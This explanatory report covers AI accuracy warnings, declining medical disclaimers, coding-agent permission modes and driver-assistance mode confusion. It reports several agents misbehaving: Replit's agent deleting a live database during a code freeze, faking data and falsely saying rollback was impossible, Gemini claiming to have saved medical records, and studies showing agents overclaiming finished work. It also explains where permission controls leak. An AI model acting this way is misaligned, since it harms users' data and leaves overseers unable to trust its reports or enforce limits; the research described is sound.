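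TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* quotes a city spokesperson who pointed out that the site already had a notice labelling the chatbot as a pilot, mentioning potential risks and encouraging users to double-check its replies with the links provided. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city left the chatbot online. The city also strengthened the notice to tell users to "always double-check" the information and, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice".

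Unlike Air Canada, the city had now made clear which source to trust. But the notice ruled out many of the uses the chatbot was meant for. A shopkeeper who asks whether she may refuse cash is asking a legal question. If she follows the notice, she has to read the web page anyway, and otherwise she may break a law of the city whose chatbot advised her. The notice also conflicted with the promise of trusted information. Blanchard and colleagues make the general point that an organisation's marketing can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is supposed to raise.

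In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced that, partly to save money, he would shut down the chatbot, which he called "unusable", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### The contract that ChatGPT allegedly signed

Users can still ask a model to guarantee its answers when the interface warns that they may be wrong. In *Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed in California on 7 July 2026, the owner of a bridal design business alleges that she did this during a conversation that lasted from midnight until 5 a.m. According to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), she questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness and asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. ChatGPT allegedly replied with an electronic signature and claimed that it was binding under a federal law from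 2000.

She wants the court to hold OpenAI to that contract. She also alleges that ChatGPT drafted defective confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers, and that OpenAI failed to warn customers that ChatGPT's advice was unreliable. The court has not ruled on any of these claims. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that one issue will be whether warnings existed and were sufficient.

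Her claim goes further than that of Moffatt, who sought compensation for a misleading statement and did not argue that the chatbot had made a contract. The model could not have kept either promise, whatever the signature's legal effect. OpenAI's software and staff control who can read a stored conversation. A promise to be truthful only adds text to the context and does not give the model a new way to check facts. The alleged reply would have been especially misleading because she was asking for reassurance when she had begun to doubt the answers.

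### The decline of medical disclaimers

Besides the warnings shown by the interface, models can write their own, but they now seem to do so much less often, at least for medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 questions from real internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025. There were 100 questions each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They list 17 models for this part of the study and asked each one every question three times. The share of answers containing a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in the 2022 group of models to 0.97% in the 2025 group.

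The researchers counted a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor did not count. Some of the decline could therefore be a change of style, from "I am an AI" to advice like "ask your pharmacist before you combine these", which may well be more useful. The researchers also used the models through the API, so they would not have seen any warning that ChatGPT or another product displays around the text.

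Sharma and colleagues report that the average share of answers with disclaimers was 26.3% in 2022, 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025, and they estimate a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year. The decline was less steady than it looks from these averages. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in 2024 one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the nine models from 2024 counted equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so most developers' models had nearly stopped including disclaimers by 2024 rather than 2025.

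The study also covered 1,500 medical images, and reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, still added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. Averaging the four models equally would give about 10%.

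Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. For images, models that diagnosed more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have judged that better models needed fewer warnings, or users may have found them tiresome. The companies have since replaced the models that Sharma and colleagues tested between February and April 2025, so the percentages do not describe current products. When a warning depends on the model to write it, its frequency can change from one version to the next. GPT-4o's rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to zero in the November 2024 version.

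### What accuracy warnings do to users

The loss of these disclaimers matters only if people act on them. Blanchard and colleagues separate three effects a warning might have: making users doubt an answer, getting them to check it, and stopping them from relying on it if it is wrong. Most of the experiments they review measured only reliance, so the results can't show where a warning failed.

The most direct test of the standard notice is a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), which the review summarises. Medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, some with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and some without. The warning had no detectable effect on whether they took ChatGPT's advice. In another experiment, Spearing and colleagues (2025) warned people about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the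 influence of the false claims they then read.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared a disclaimer that stayed on the screen with highlighting the words the model was uncertain about and with giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Their 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. Each method reduced excessive reliance in some conditions, but the methods generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after making a poor choice.

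A warning can do harm if it only makes people more suspicious of every answer equally. Suppose a chatbot answers eight out of ten questions correctly, and a warning leads a user to reject some answers at random. On average, four out of five rejected answers will be right. A useful warning has to make users reject a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and a sentence that is identical under every reply doesn't help them do that.

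More specific information has worked better. When Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail, those people caught more of its errors in three different kinds of task. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, whereas explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources make checking easier, but users still need a reason to check. The chatbot's reply to Moffatt linked to the correct rule, but the reply seemed to answer the question completely, which gave him little reason to follow the link.

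A model can also express doubt in its own words. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people were better at telling a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones when the wording matched the model's actual confidence. Blanchard and colleagues list no experiment that directly compares such wording with a fixed notice in the interface, so the evidence that the wording works better is indirect. Field studies of chatbots run by real organisations are also rare. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) suggests that people may trust an official chatbot more than a general one, which is plausible, but the review treats it as an open question.

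These results raise a concern about the Georgia ruling. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomes the ruling for encouraging companies to warn users repeatedly and to reduce errors. But if courts give much weight to general warnings, a company can improve its legal position with a notice that barely helps the people who read it.

### Who should voice the warning

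In 2023 Willison argued that the product, rather than the model, should issue warnings. The medical study gives one reason to agree, since a disclaimer written by the model can disappear in the next version, while a line in the interface stays until somebody removes it. Riehl's conversation gives another, because ChatGPT contradicted its own warning one message later but could not delete the line below the text box.

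The experiments, however, suggest that a permanent warning line achieves little. Willison's argument is more convincing for specific warnings based on facts that the product's software can establish. In Riehl's case, the software could have detected a link in his message and displayed "ChatGPT has not opened this link" under every reply about it. That notice would have been true and relevant to the document he was asking about, and the model could not have persuaded him as easily to disregard it. Air Canada could have displayed its current refund rule next to any reply on bereavement fares, so that Moffatt would have seen the contradiction without clicking a link.

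For many questions the software has no such fact. It can't easily determine whether an answer about two medicines is doubtful, so the model's own expression of uncertainty may be the best signal the user can get. But that expression has to vary with the answer. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to how serious the case is. If models attached a disclaimer to every answer, users would probably learn to skip it, as they seem to skip the notice at the bottom of the screen. It would be better for the model to say which part of an answer it is unsure of, and why.

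The model needs the accuracy warning in its context, regardless of where the warning comes from, just as it needs the model name that the interface shows on a reply. Without the warning, it could easily assure a New York shopkeeper that the city's accuracy warning does not apply to her question about refusing cash.

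## Agents that misreport what was saved, deleted or can be undone

Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which could only describe a refund, an agent is a language model that product software allows to run commands, edit files or alter databases, often in many steps without a user watching. The user may learn what the agent did only from its own report, and may then ask it whether the change can be undone. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds software from plain-language instructions, deleted a customer's live database and wrongly told him the data could not be recovered.

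### The database that Replit's agent deleted

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) recounts the incident through his posts. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

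On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Then he found that it had deleted his production database, which held the live data. It did this during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing without permission.

The agent admitted to "a catastrophic error of judgement" and, at Lemkin's request, rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. It also told him that it had destroyed every version of his database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually, which probably means he started the rollback himself. The Register dates his post about the recovery to 19 July, but the copy in LatestLY is dated 18 July, perhaps because of time zones.

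On 20 July he declared another freeze and reported that the agent broke it within seconds. That day Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". According to NDTV, he also said that users could restore Replit's backups with one click. He offered a refund and promised a postmortem.

A user may well trust an agent more after it has admitted a serious mistake, but Lemkin's agent was right that it had deleted the data and wrong that the data couldn't be recovered. If he had accepted its account, he would have started rebuilding data that he could have restored.

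### An unenforced freeze and an overlooked rollback

Lemkin's freeze existed only as words in the conversation. The agent had the same access to the database after he declared it as before, so the data was safe only as long as the model complied. Lemkin said the agent had disobeyed even an instruction he gave "eleven times in ALL CAPS," apparently not to invent data. He concluded that users of such products had no way to enforce a freeze.

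Replit did have a rollback feature and had described it publicly. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which promised that a rollback would discard later changes, including "any database changes". The guide described this as a feature of the development environment, where a programmer builds and tests, so a careful reader might have wondered whether it covered live data, but the agent expressed no such doubt.

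Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or was unaware of the recovery options. His own site, SaaStr, later supported the second explanation, saying the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. Both explanations could be true. Deleting a database without a backup is usually permanent, so an agent without that documentation may have given the typical answer.

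Fixing one problem would not have fixed the other. An enforced freeze would have prevented the deletion, but the agent would still have misinformed the next customer who asked about rollback. If the agent had been given the right documentation, it could still have deleted the database, though Lemkin would have got his data back sooner and with less alarm.

### What Replit changed

Replit's main response was to separate the development database from the production one. Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of a Replit blog post, describes the separation as a beta for new apps that Replit would later extend to everyone. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now works on the development database and, for most apps, can look at production data only through a read-only copy. This protects the production data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

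Replit also improved the agent's ability to consult documentation before it responds, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025). This directly addresses the false answer about rollback. Sawers (2025) reported on 1 October that Replit had recently launched a planning mode, in which users can discuss designs and task lists without altering code or data. This mode is the closest thing to the freeze Lemkin wanted, but users have to select it, and typing "code freeze" in the chat may not have the same effect.

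Replit warns users that the setting "REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production" in the command line does not mean the workspace is using the production database, because the setting describes Replit's own platform. An agent that reads the same line could still easily make this mistake and tell its user that it is connected to live data.

Rollback can also change the agent's memory. Before restoring an earlier version, Replit now lists what the rollback will affect: files, the agent's memory, tasks and, if the user ticks a checkbox, the database. After a full rollback, the agent may have no record of the mistake that made the rollback necessary. If the user leaves the database out, the agent's restored memory could describe tables that have since changed.

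### Which restrictions the software enforces

Most coding agents now offer a range of modes, from only planning, to asking before each action, to acting freely. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In "Accept edits" mode, it can change files in the working folder without asking. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Bypass mode skips nearly all checks.

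Anthropic tells users that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Written instructions like Lemkin's freeze influence what the model attempts but don't change what the software allows.

Claude Code's plan mode is harder to classify. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (December 2025), the programmer Ronacher inspected how it was implemented. The editing tools were still available, though he had assumed they would become read-only. The only enforcement he could find was a short prompt, repeated at intervals, telling the model that plan mode was active and it must not make changes.

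Anthropic states in its current documentation that edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where bypass mode is available. Anthropic may have added the block after Ronacher's inspection, or he may have been looking at the exception, since he normally gives Claude all permissions.

The exception could affect many people. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode as of June 2026. Making bypass mode available, even without turning it on, also removes the block. The status bar apparently reads "plan mode on" either way, so the same label can mean that the software prevents edits or that the model has only been told not to make them. On a page about planning, Anthropic omits the exception and states that Claude cannot edit files until the engineer accepts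 the plan. A model that learned about plan mode from that page would wrongly assure some users that their files cannot be edited before they accept the plan.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, separates two settings that Claude Code's modes combine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox limits what a command can reach, while the approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user. On macOS and Linux, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so a forbidden write fails. OpenAI recommends the read-only setting for planning. The model's prompt also describes the sandbox options, which should help the model explain why a write failed. This is a good arrangement because the protection doesn't depend on that description.

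The code editor Cursor enforced its plan mode less firmly. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, a forum thread about a version from March 2026, Cursor's staff called such edits a known issue. In another thread, *Plan mode allows editing files still*, they advised a user to switch from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, with which plan mode was more stable. A restriction enforced by the software should work equally well with every model, so this advice suggests that Cursor was relying at least partly on the model to obey instructions.

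In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier treats a user's instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. The model can't lift the restriction by deciding that its conditions have been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and the message containing it can disappear when Claude Code compacts a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule to anyone who needs a guarantee, though a rule against commands beginning "git push" does not catch the same command written as "git -C . push".

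| What the user says or sets | What stops a forbidden change | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Code freeze", typed to Replit's agent in July 2025 | The model's compliance | The agent deleted the database |
| "Don't push", typed in Claude Code's auto mode | A classifier that rereads the conversation | Compaction can remove the message |
| Claude Code's plan mode | The software blocks edits | No block in terminal sessions with bypass available |
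| A deny rule for a command in Claude Code | The software refuses matching commands | The same command in another form |
| Codex's read-only setting | The operating system | The user can approve an exception |
| Replit's separate databases | The agent gets a read-only copy of live data | Replit promises this only for "most apps" |

Making an agent ask before each action restricts it, but this works only if the user reads the request. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may exist because most individual requests are harmless, but someone who has approved dozens of routine commands may also approve a destructive one out of habit.

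### Switching modes in the middle of a task

If a Claude Code user leaves auto mode while the classifier is checking an action, the software discards the verdict if the new mode would not have required that check, and usually asks the user instead. A permission rule added while the agent is working takes effect from the agent's next action. Before version 2.1.234, Claude Code did not run the permissions command until the agent had finished its turn, so a user could not use it to stop something the agent was about to do.

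The controls themselves can cause mode errors of the kind Norman found in text editors. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally moves to the next mode, and from plan mode it leaves planning. But when a finished plan is waiting for approval, Shift+Tab approves it, and Claude starts editing. An older and worse bug, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.235, affected requests for permission to edit a file. The user could select "No" and type a comment explaining why, but pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. The agent would then have had a record of the user's permission but not of the objection.

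In a similar case that Cursor confirmed, *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a user reported that plan mode had begun to carry out a plan without approval. The agent claimed that the user had written "Implement the plan as specified…", which the user had not. Cursor's staff treated the message as a hallucination, but the product software may have inserted the sentence in the user's name, as it might when someone clicks a button to start the work. In that case the model would have reported its context accurately. Finding out which happened would require a record of the input the model received.

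### The medical records that Gemini claimed to have saved

Restricting what an agent can do doesn't make its reports true. The simplest false report is a claim to have done something when nothing happened, and this also occurs outside programming. Practically Networked reports that Joe D., a retired software quality engineer, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to organise his prescriptions and diagnoses into a medical profile. He asked whether Gemini had stored the information for future conversations. According to Digital Watch's *Google’s Gemini admitted lying to placate a user*, it claimed to have saved the data and later said it had made this up to "placate" him.

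Google does not consider it a security problem when models make things up, although people commonly report it, according to the subheading of The Register's original story of 17 February 2026, *Gemini lies to user about health info*. Google's position is defensible in a narrow sense, since no attacker gained access to anything. But users who think their records are safe may not keep another copy, and a false "I haven't saved this" would mislead users about their privacy.

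Gemini's explanation, with the word "placate" that made the headlines, came only after Joe D. had challenged its first answer, so it is weak evidence of why the model gave that answer. As with ChatGPT's assurances to Brooks, neither of Gemini's answers about storage is independent evidence of what the software did. Joe D., who is legally blind, needed confirmation from the software that stores the data, in a form that works with a screen reader.

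### How often agents misreport their work

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of agent failures and found that 10.3% involved an agent misrepresenting its actions, another 3.2% the state of its environment, and 3.1% its tools or capabilities. The last category would include the false answer about Replit's rollback. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents' reports are wrong.

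*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions, and inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the problems it identified. It counted a problem only if the developer objected, so it left out false reports that nobody noticed.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* by sampling reports at random from a collection of real sessions. One researcher compared each report with the log of the agent's commands and their results, and another checked the judgement. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support, and 100 of those contained several. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the share of reports containing a false claim is probably lower.

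The researchers separately studied 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them. About 69% overstated the success of the task, often when the agent had done some real work. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the previous version, which was still running.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested a narrower claim under controlled conditions in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The tasks were feasible, and the files fitted within each model's context. The researchers then used the log to check whether the agent had seen at least one distinctive line of every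 file, which is a very lenient test of reading.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A little over half of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

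How often agents overclaim depends on the kind of task. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small code repositories in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. In 12 attempts, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported success, and the worst two did so twice. Smyth and colleagues deliberately used large collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Agents seem more likely to overclaim, and users least likely to check, when the work is long and tedious.

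A possible cause is that training rewards reports that look successful. If graders see only a model's final answer, an honest "I read 40 of the 60 files" may score worse than a false claim to have read them all. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier model o3 and trained it to admit failure on impossible tasks. The newer GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

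The most relevant test for claims like Gemini's compares what the agent said with the data it was supposed to change. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) did this with AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps whose databases show whether a task succeeded. Agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Other models that tried to spot these cases from the logs did little better than chance.

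Yang and colleagues had more success by checking one claim at a time. They gave GPT-6 Astra the report, the log and a list of typical errors, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. It caught only 60% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They developed the list from similar sessions, so it might work less well on different ones.

An agent's report can be accurate and still leave out the action that matters. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' summaries with the logs of 5,851 real sessions and found that a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of the omitted actions, such as opening files, are presumably routine and not worth reporting, but a deletion can be among them. The product should therefore list deletions from its own log, next to the button that reverses them.

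## Driver assistance: when driver, display and car disagree about the mode

A programmer who wrongly thinks plan mode is protecting their files and a driver who wrongly thinks the car is steering have made the same kind of mistake, but the driver may have only a few seconds to find out. Much of the early research on such mistakes concerned pilots. Sarter and Woods, who wrote the 1995 paper "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?", are a standard source for the idea of mode awareness. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) summarises mode awareness as knowing which automation is active, how well it performs and what the human still has to do.

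A driver may know that the automation is on but be mistaken about what it will do, or understand both and forget that part of the job is still theirs. Pilots train on the aircraft they fly, but people often buy a car with driver assistance and get no training in how to use it.

### What a Level 2 system does

The engineering organisation SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over even if the car gives no warning, because the system can't detect all of its own failures. At Level 3, under certain conditions, the car also monitors the road, and the driver may do something else until the car signals the driver to take over.

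A Level 2 system combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps to a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with lane centring, which steers. Either can stop while the other continues, so "on" can mean that one or both are running. The table compares a 2019 Tesla Model S running Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, with a Volvo that Kim and colleagues used in an experiment.

| What happens | Who steers afterwards | Who controls the speed | How the driver can find out |
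|---|---|---|---|
| The driver brakes in the Volvo | Driver | Driver | A change on the display |
| The Volvo cannot detect the lane markings | Driver | Car | A change on the display |
| The driver keeps pressing the accelerator in the Volvo | Driver | Driver | A change on the display |
| The driver keeps pressing the accelerator in the Tesla | Car | Driver | After six seconds, a message that cruise control will not brake |

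Holding down the accelerator ended all assistance in the Volvo, but the Tesla kept steering, so a driver who had learned the rule in one car would be wrong about the other.

Most of this information appears as icons in the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel. In a typical design, the lane lines disappear from the display when the cameras can't detect any on the road, and the picture of the vehicle ahead disappears when the radar loses it over the crest of a hill. The driver has to notice that something is missing. Some manufacturers add a sound, though drivers often find this annoying, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that insurers fund.

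### Drivers who thought the car was steering

In *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed videos of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, England. All of them had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping before. They received a brief introduction to Autopilot, and a safety driver sat beside them.

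The researchers counted five mode confusions among four of the drivers, and report that each time the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off. One driver wanted to see whether the car would take an exit by itself. The driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, but a slight touch had already switched Autopilot off. When the car failed to turn, the driver took the wheel and told the safety driver, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." The driver never realised that nobody had been steering for a moment. Another driver tried to engage Autopilot with the control stalk, then let go of the wheel although the display still showed manual driving.

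Both drivers were alert, so their mistake was about the mode. But five cases in roughly eight hours of driving are too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen. The videos also came from an experiment on handing over control, in which the researchers repeatedly prompted drivers to switch Autopilot on and off. An ordinary commute would probably include fewer switches, and so fewer chances to get the mode wrong.

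In the same videos, Autopilot displayed a message after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel and added a tone 15 seconds later. Eleven of the 12 drivers triggered the message, 20 times in total, and the tone followed seven times. One driver missed the message, looked confused when the tone sounded, and put their hands back only after the safety driver explained what to do, by which time 77 seconds had passed. Banks and colleagues class this as mode confusion too, although Autopilot was on and the driver seems simply not to have looked at the display. The driver had been looking outside the car, as a Level 2 driver should, which leaves less time to watch the icons.

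In Wilson and colleagues' *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), 21 drivers used a Level 2 car on a public highway in normal traffic. Kim and colleagues summarise its findings on mode confusion. Some drivers thought the car was in automated mode when they were responsible for driving. They often learned of a mode change from the car's speed and not from the display, for example when they expected the car to slow down and it didn't. Drivers failed to notice an unintended deactivation even though the car gave both a sound and a visual signal.

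Kim and colleagues ran their own experiment in September 2022, published in 2025, and included Level 3. Sixteen people drove the Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. They used Level 2 whenever they liked, and on some stretches they could switch to a simulated Level 3, in which a hidden driver in the back seat took control.

Three drivers accidentally switched off Level 2 a total of six times by pressing the brake or the accelerator. They noticed after a while but couldn't explain it. One said, "I do not know why (it disengaged)," and guessed that they might be pressing something. Drivers were also confused three times when Level 3 ended. Two of them had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to it, but it switched to manual driving. This mistake is dangerous because a driver who expects Level 2 to steer may not steer. All three cases came at a driver's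 first takeover request, which suggests that people learn quickly what happens when Level 3 ends.

Drivers also tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it was not available, 16 times with one display design and three times with another. Kim and colleagues found nothing in the displays or the interviews to explain the difference, so they attributed the attempts to trial and error rather than crediting the second design. They may be right, since a few persistent drivers could produce such a difference, but it is large enough to justify a separate experiment.

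Experience may not prevent every problem. Banks and colleagues cite a case study by Endsley, a researcher in this field who recorded her own driving in a Tesla over six months and still had problems. They suggest this was partly because Tesla's software updates kept making subtle changes to how the system worked.

### Misreading the mode or trusting it too much

Five of the 16 drivers in Gothenburg took their hands off the wheel during Level 2, although the researchers had told them to keep supervising. They may have thought they were in Level 3, misunderstood the instructions, or been testing the car. In two of the 11 incidents the drivers kept their hands close to the wheel, which suggests testing. *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring* (Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes drivers who neglect the road because they mistake the mode from drivers who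 do so deliberately. A clearer mode signal could help the first group but would give the second no new information.

Kurpiers and colleagues at BMW propose a way to investigate this disagreement in a chapter of *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles* (Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues, 2020). They first give participants a questionnaire about what each system does, where its limits are, and what its icons and buttons mean. The participants then drive in a simulator, first manually, then at Level 2, Level 3 and Level 2 again, with eight to ten minutes in each automated phase. At the end, the car silently fails to follow a bend, and the researchers record whether the driver steps in. They then interview the driver.

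The main measure is the attention ratio, the share of a phase that a driver spends looking at a particular area, such as the centre of the road. A driver who understands the modes should watch the road about as much in Level 2 as in manual driving, and should not watch it less after a period in Level 3.

Feldhütter and colleagues found a very different pattern in a simulator study of this kind. Drivers spent 89% of the time looking at the centre of the road in manual driving, 51% in the first Level 2 phase and 18% in the second, which followed a Level 3 phase. When the car failed to follow a bend, only 16% of drivers intervened before it began to leave its course, and 29% still had not intervened by the time it had left its course completely.

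Kurpiers and colleagues call this a typical failure of mode awareness. But Feldhütter and colleagues, who also interviewed their 45 drivers, blamed overreliance on a system that had worked very well until then. The gaze figures fit either explanation. Overreliance must be at least part of the cause, because attention had already fallen from 89% to 51% before the Level 3 phase, when drivers had less to confuse. Kurpiers and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness could also have contributed to the later fall. They have not validated their method, and its most informative part, the silent failure, is too dangerous to stage on a public road.

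Another simulator study in the same book supports the view that people can tell the levels apart and still neglect the road. Forster and colleagues told 49 participants that they could work on a visual search task whenever they felt safe and comfortable doing so. Participants did more of the task in Level 3 than in Level 2, but the amount they did in Level 2 also rose until the third of five rounds, as they got used to the system.

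Something similar happens over longer periods on real roads. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month of driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, people were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. They had presumably become better at reading the display during the month, so growing confusion about the mode probably doesn't explain the change.

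In a later survey, IIHS found that 53% of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving (*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). Such drivers may know which mode the car is in and still overestimate what that mode can do.

### What people infer from a name or an icon

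Some of this overestimation may begin before anyone drives the car. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers about five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Interviewers gave each person two of the names, chosen at random, without mentioning the manufacturer or explaining the system. They asked which activities would be safe while each system was running.

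Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, against 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to take a nap with Autopilot on, and 3% with the others. Few respondents had driven a car with such a system, so the survey measures first impressions. It also shows that a name can lead people to underestimate a system. IIHS notes that Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, since it used a camera to check where they were looking. At most a third of those asked about Super Cruise thought hands-free driving would be safe.

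The other 2019 IIHS study, *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020), tested whether people understood a display. The researchers showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Half saw a simple instrument cluster and half a more complex one. Half of the participants received a short introduction to the icons beforehand. After each video, the researchers asked what the system was doing and, if a function was inactive, why.

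Almost everyone recognised when cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect, and the introduction did not help. Most people also failed to recognise that lane centring was inactive if they had not had the introduction. Many recognised this after the introduction, though they often couldn't explain why.

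These participants had nothing to do but watch, and they knew that questions were coming. Drivers have to look at the road and may not be thinking about the display, so the results probably overstate how well people understand such icons in traffic. The participants also made errors about the states in which a driver most needs to act, such as when cruise control has not detected the vehicle ahead and the driver has to brake.

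### The accelerator in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

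The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts that both sides accepted. Pressing the accelerator overrode cruise control but left automatic steering on. The car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake, and it crashed about 66 seconds later. According to one passage of the order, McGee received no other alert before the crash. But according to a footnote, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, too late to help, and no cause was recorded.

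The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not apply the emergency brakes. Six years later, Tesla and the plaintiffs still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. Each side stood to gain from its own answer, but if lawyers and engineers with access to the car's data could dispute this, McGee could hardly have worked it out from the dashboard.

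The driver had stopped paying attention. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe if he had met his responsibilities as a Level 2 driver.

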